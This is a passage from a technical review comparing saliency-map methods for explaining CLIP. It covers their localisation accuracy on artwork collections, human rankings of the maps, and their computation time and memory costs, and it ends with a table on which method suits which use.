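Khan and Lee claim the best result among methods for vision transformers, but that group has only three entries. One of them, gScoreCAM, is at a disadvantage because it weights the channels of a convolutional network. Chen and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results for it on RN50x4 and RN50x16, where they found it comparable to ScoreCAM. In a supplementary test on RN50x16 with ten kinds of scene, its average overlap was slightly higher than ScoreCAM's, at 0.216 against 0.190. On that model, gScoreCAM would therefore probably score close to ScoreCAM's 20.43% in the COCO test, which is about level with TCLIP. The six-point gap between them in the table is weak evidence of which method is better.

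The TCLIP paper, *What does CLIP see per token?*, also reports no deletion or insertion results. All its numbers measure localisation, although its title is about what the model sees.

### Seven methods on artworks

Schneider compared seven methods, none of them her own, on two collections of artworks with boxes around saints, their attributes and other subjects. For each method, she used the threshold that gave the highest box accuracy, so no method scored lower because of a badly chosen threshold. The table shows results for two levels of required overlap.

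| Method | Model | ArtDL, 0.3 | ArtDL, 0.5 | IconArt, 0.3 | IconArt, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | RN50x16 | 52.3% | 30.2% | 28.8% | 14.8% |
| LeGrad | ViT-B/32 | 43.8% | 25.5% | 27.2% | 13.7% |
| gScoreCAM | RN50x16 | 38.2% | 17.3% | 23.4% | 11.2% |
| ScoreCAM | RN50x16 | 35.6% | 16.7% | 24.1% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | RN50x16 | 26.8% | 7.0% | 13.9% | 3.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | RN50x16 | 24.2% | 11.7% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
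| LayerCAM | RN50x16 | 24.8% | 8.7% | 17.8% | 6.3% |

This is good evidence for CLIP Surgery as a way to find objects. It beat five other methods on the same model, on images unlike the photographs its developers had tested it on. Its lead over LeGrad is less certain because LeGrad ran on ViT-B/32, which has a coarse grid. The comparison doesn't include Grad-ECLIP or TCLIP.

All the methods did poorly on small objects. On IconArt, at the lower overlap level, CLIP Surgery found only 8.6% of objects that covered less than 1% of the picture, compared with 66.2% of large objects. Nearly half of IconArt's objects are that small, compared with 19% of ArtDL's, which explains part of the difference in results between the two collections.

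Schneider then asked 33 people to mark where they saw a named subject in a painting and to rank the seven maps by how well they matched. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM ranked highest. People agreed closely about visible things such as the flowers in a Monet (Kendall's $W$ of 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings), but much less about "lustful". The rankings compare the maps with what people see, so they measure how plausible the maps are rather than how faithful.

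For a painting of the crucifixion, the maps for "thief" differed. ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM weakly marked both thieves, while LeGrad marked only the feet of one. Schneider suggests that CLIP lacks a clear concept of a thief that carries over to such scenes. That may be true, but the maps could also be poor descriptions of what CLIP does. Covering the two figures and measuring the change in the CLIP score for "thief" would help distinguish these explanations.

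### Time, memory and the number of labels

Zhao and colleagues timed nine methods on one RTX 3090 graphics card, from giving CLIP the image and text to getting the finished map. The right-hand column shows this time multiplied by the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set.

| Method | Seconds per image | Time for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.0114 | 10 minutes |
| Raw attention | 0.0117 | 10 minutes |
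| MaskCLIP | 0.0117 | 10 minutes |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.0165 | 14 minutes |
| GAME | 0.0228 | 19 minutes |
| Rollout | 0.0298 | 25 minutes |
| M2IB | 0.5781 | 8 hours |
| CLIP Surgery | 2.9423 | 41 hours |
| RISE | 6.2376 | 87 hours |

For a single text, avoiding the backward pass saves almost no time. Grad-ECLIP takes about 5 milliseconds longer than MaskCLIP, and Grad-CAM is as fast as raw attention. Their backward passes are short because they stop in the upper layers.

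CLIP Surgery's time of 2.94 seconds is surprisingly long. Schneider recommends the method for real-time use because it needs only one altered forward pass, and the second path should add much less than another full pass. Encoding the text may take up much of the time, since CLIP Surgery averages 85 caption templates for each category name and also needs other labels for the subtraction. If Zhao and colleagues counted this encoding in the time for each image, a program with a fixed list of labels could run far faster by encoding the texts only once.

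Khan and Lee describe TCLIP as orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier methods. This is true of ScoreCAM and RISE, which need about 120 and 320 times as many forward passes as TCLIP, but not of Grad-CAM, GAME or Grad-ECLIP. A complete backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. On the same model, TCLIP's 25 forward passes therefore take at least eight times as much computation as one forward and one complete backward pass. The difference is larger for Grad-ECLIP, which needs only a partial backward pass. A graphics card can process the 25 copies together, which saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

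Avoiding gradients saves time when there are many labels, because a gradient map needs a backward pass for each label. At about 5 milliseconds each, a thousand Grad-ECLIP maps of one image would take roughly 5 seconds. By the same rough estimate, TCLIP's 25 forward passes through ViT-B/16 take 0.3 seconds, so TCLIP would become faster than Grad-ECLIP at around sixty labels. MaskCLIP would be faster even for a single label.

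How much memory is saved by avoiding gradients depends on how far back the gradient would go. GAME needs the attention weights of every layer and their derivatives, so the software has to store much of the forward pass. Grad-ECLIP needs these only for the last layer. Khan and Lee criticise both methods, but their objection that backpropagation takes a lot of memory applies more to GAME.

Engineers often export models for deployment in a format that can't run a backward pass. Forward maps are useful here if the exported model gives access to its patch vectors or attention weights. RISE works even if the model returns only an image vector or a score.

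### Choosing a map

The table lists the computation needed for one image and one text. The forward maps in the first five rows can reuse their image passes to match the same image to more texts.

| Method | Question answered | Passes needed | Best-supported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct similarity map | Where the object is, but often reversed | 1 forward | A baseline for other maps |
| MaskCLIP | Where each category is | 1 forward | Fast, rough labelling with many categories |
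| CLIP Surgery | Where the object is | 1 altered forward | Boxes and outlines |
| TCLIP | Where the thing named by one word is | 25 forward | Locating a single large object |
| Patch contributions | What each patch adds directly to the score | 1 forward | Locating objects and dividing the score; no deletion results in these comparisons |
| LeGrad | Mainly where the object is | 1 forward, 1 backward | Boxes with vision transformers |
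| Grad-ECLIP | Which parts support the score | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | Explaining the match with one text |
| CCI | Which regions the score depends on | 8 forward with seven clusters | Checking whether the object or the background drove a result |
| gScoreCAM | Which regions raise the score | 301 forward, 1 backward | Boxes with CLIP's ResNets |
| ScoreCAM | Which regions raise the score | 3,073 forward with RN50x16 | Boxes with CLIP's ResNets when gradients are unavailable |
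| RISE | Which regions raise the score | About 8,000 forward | Models that return only a score |
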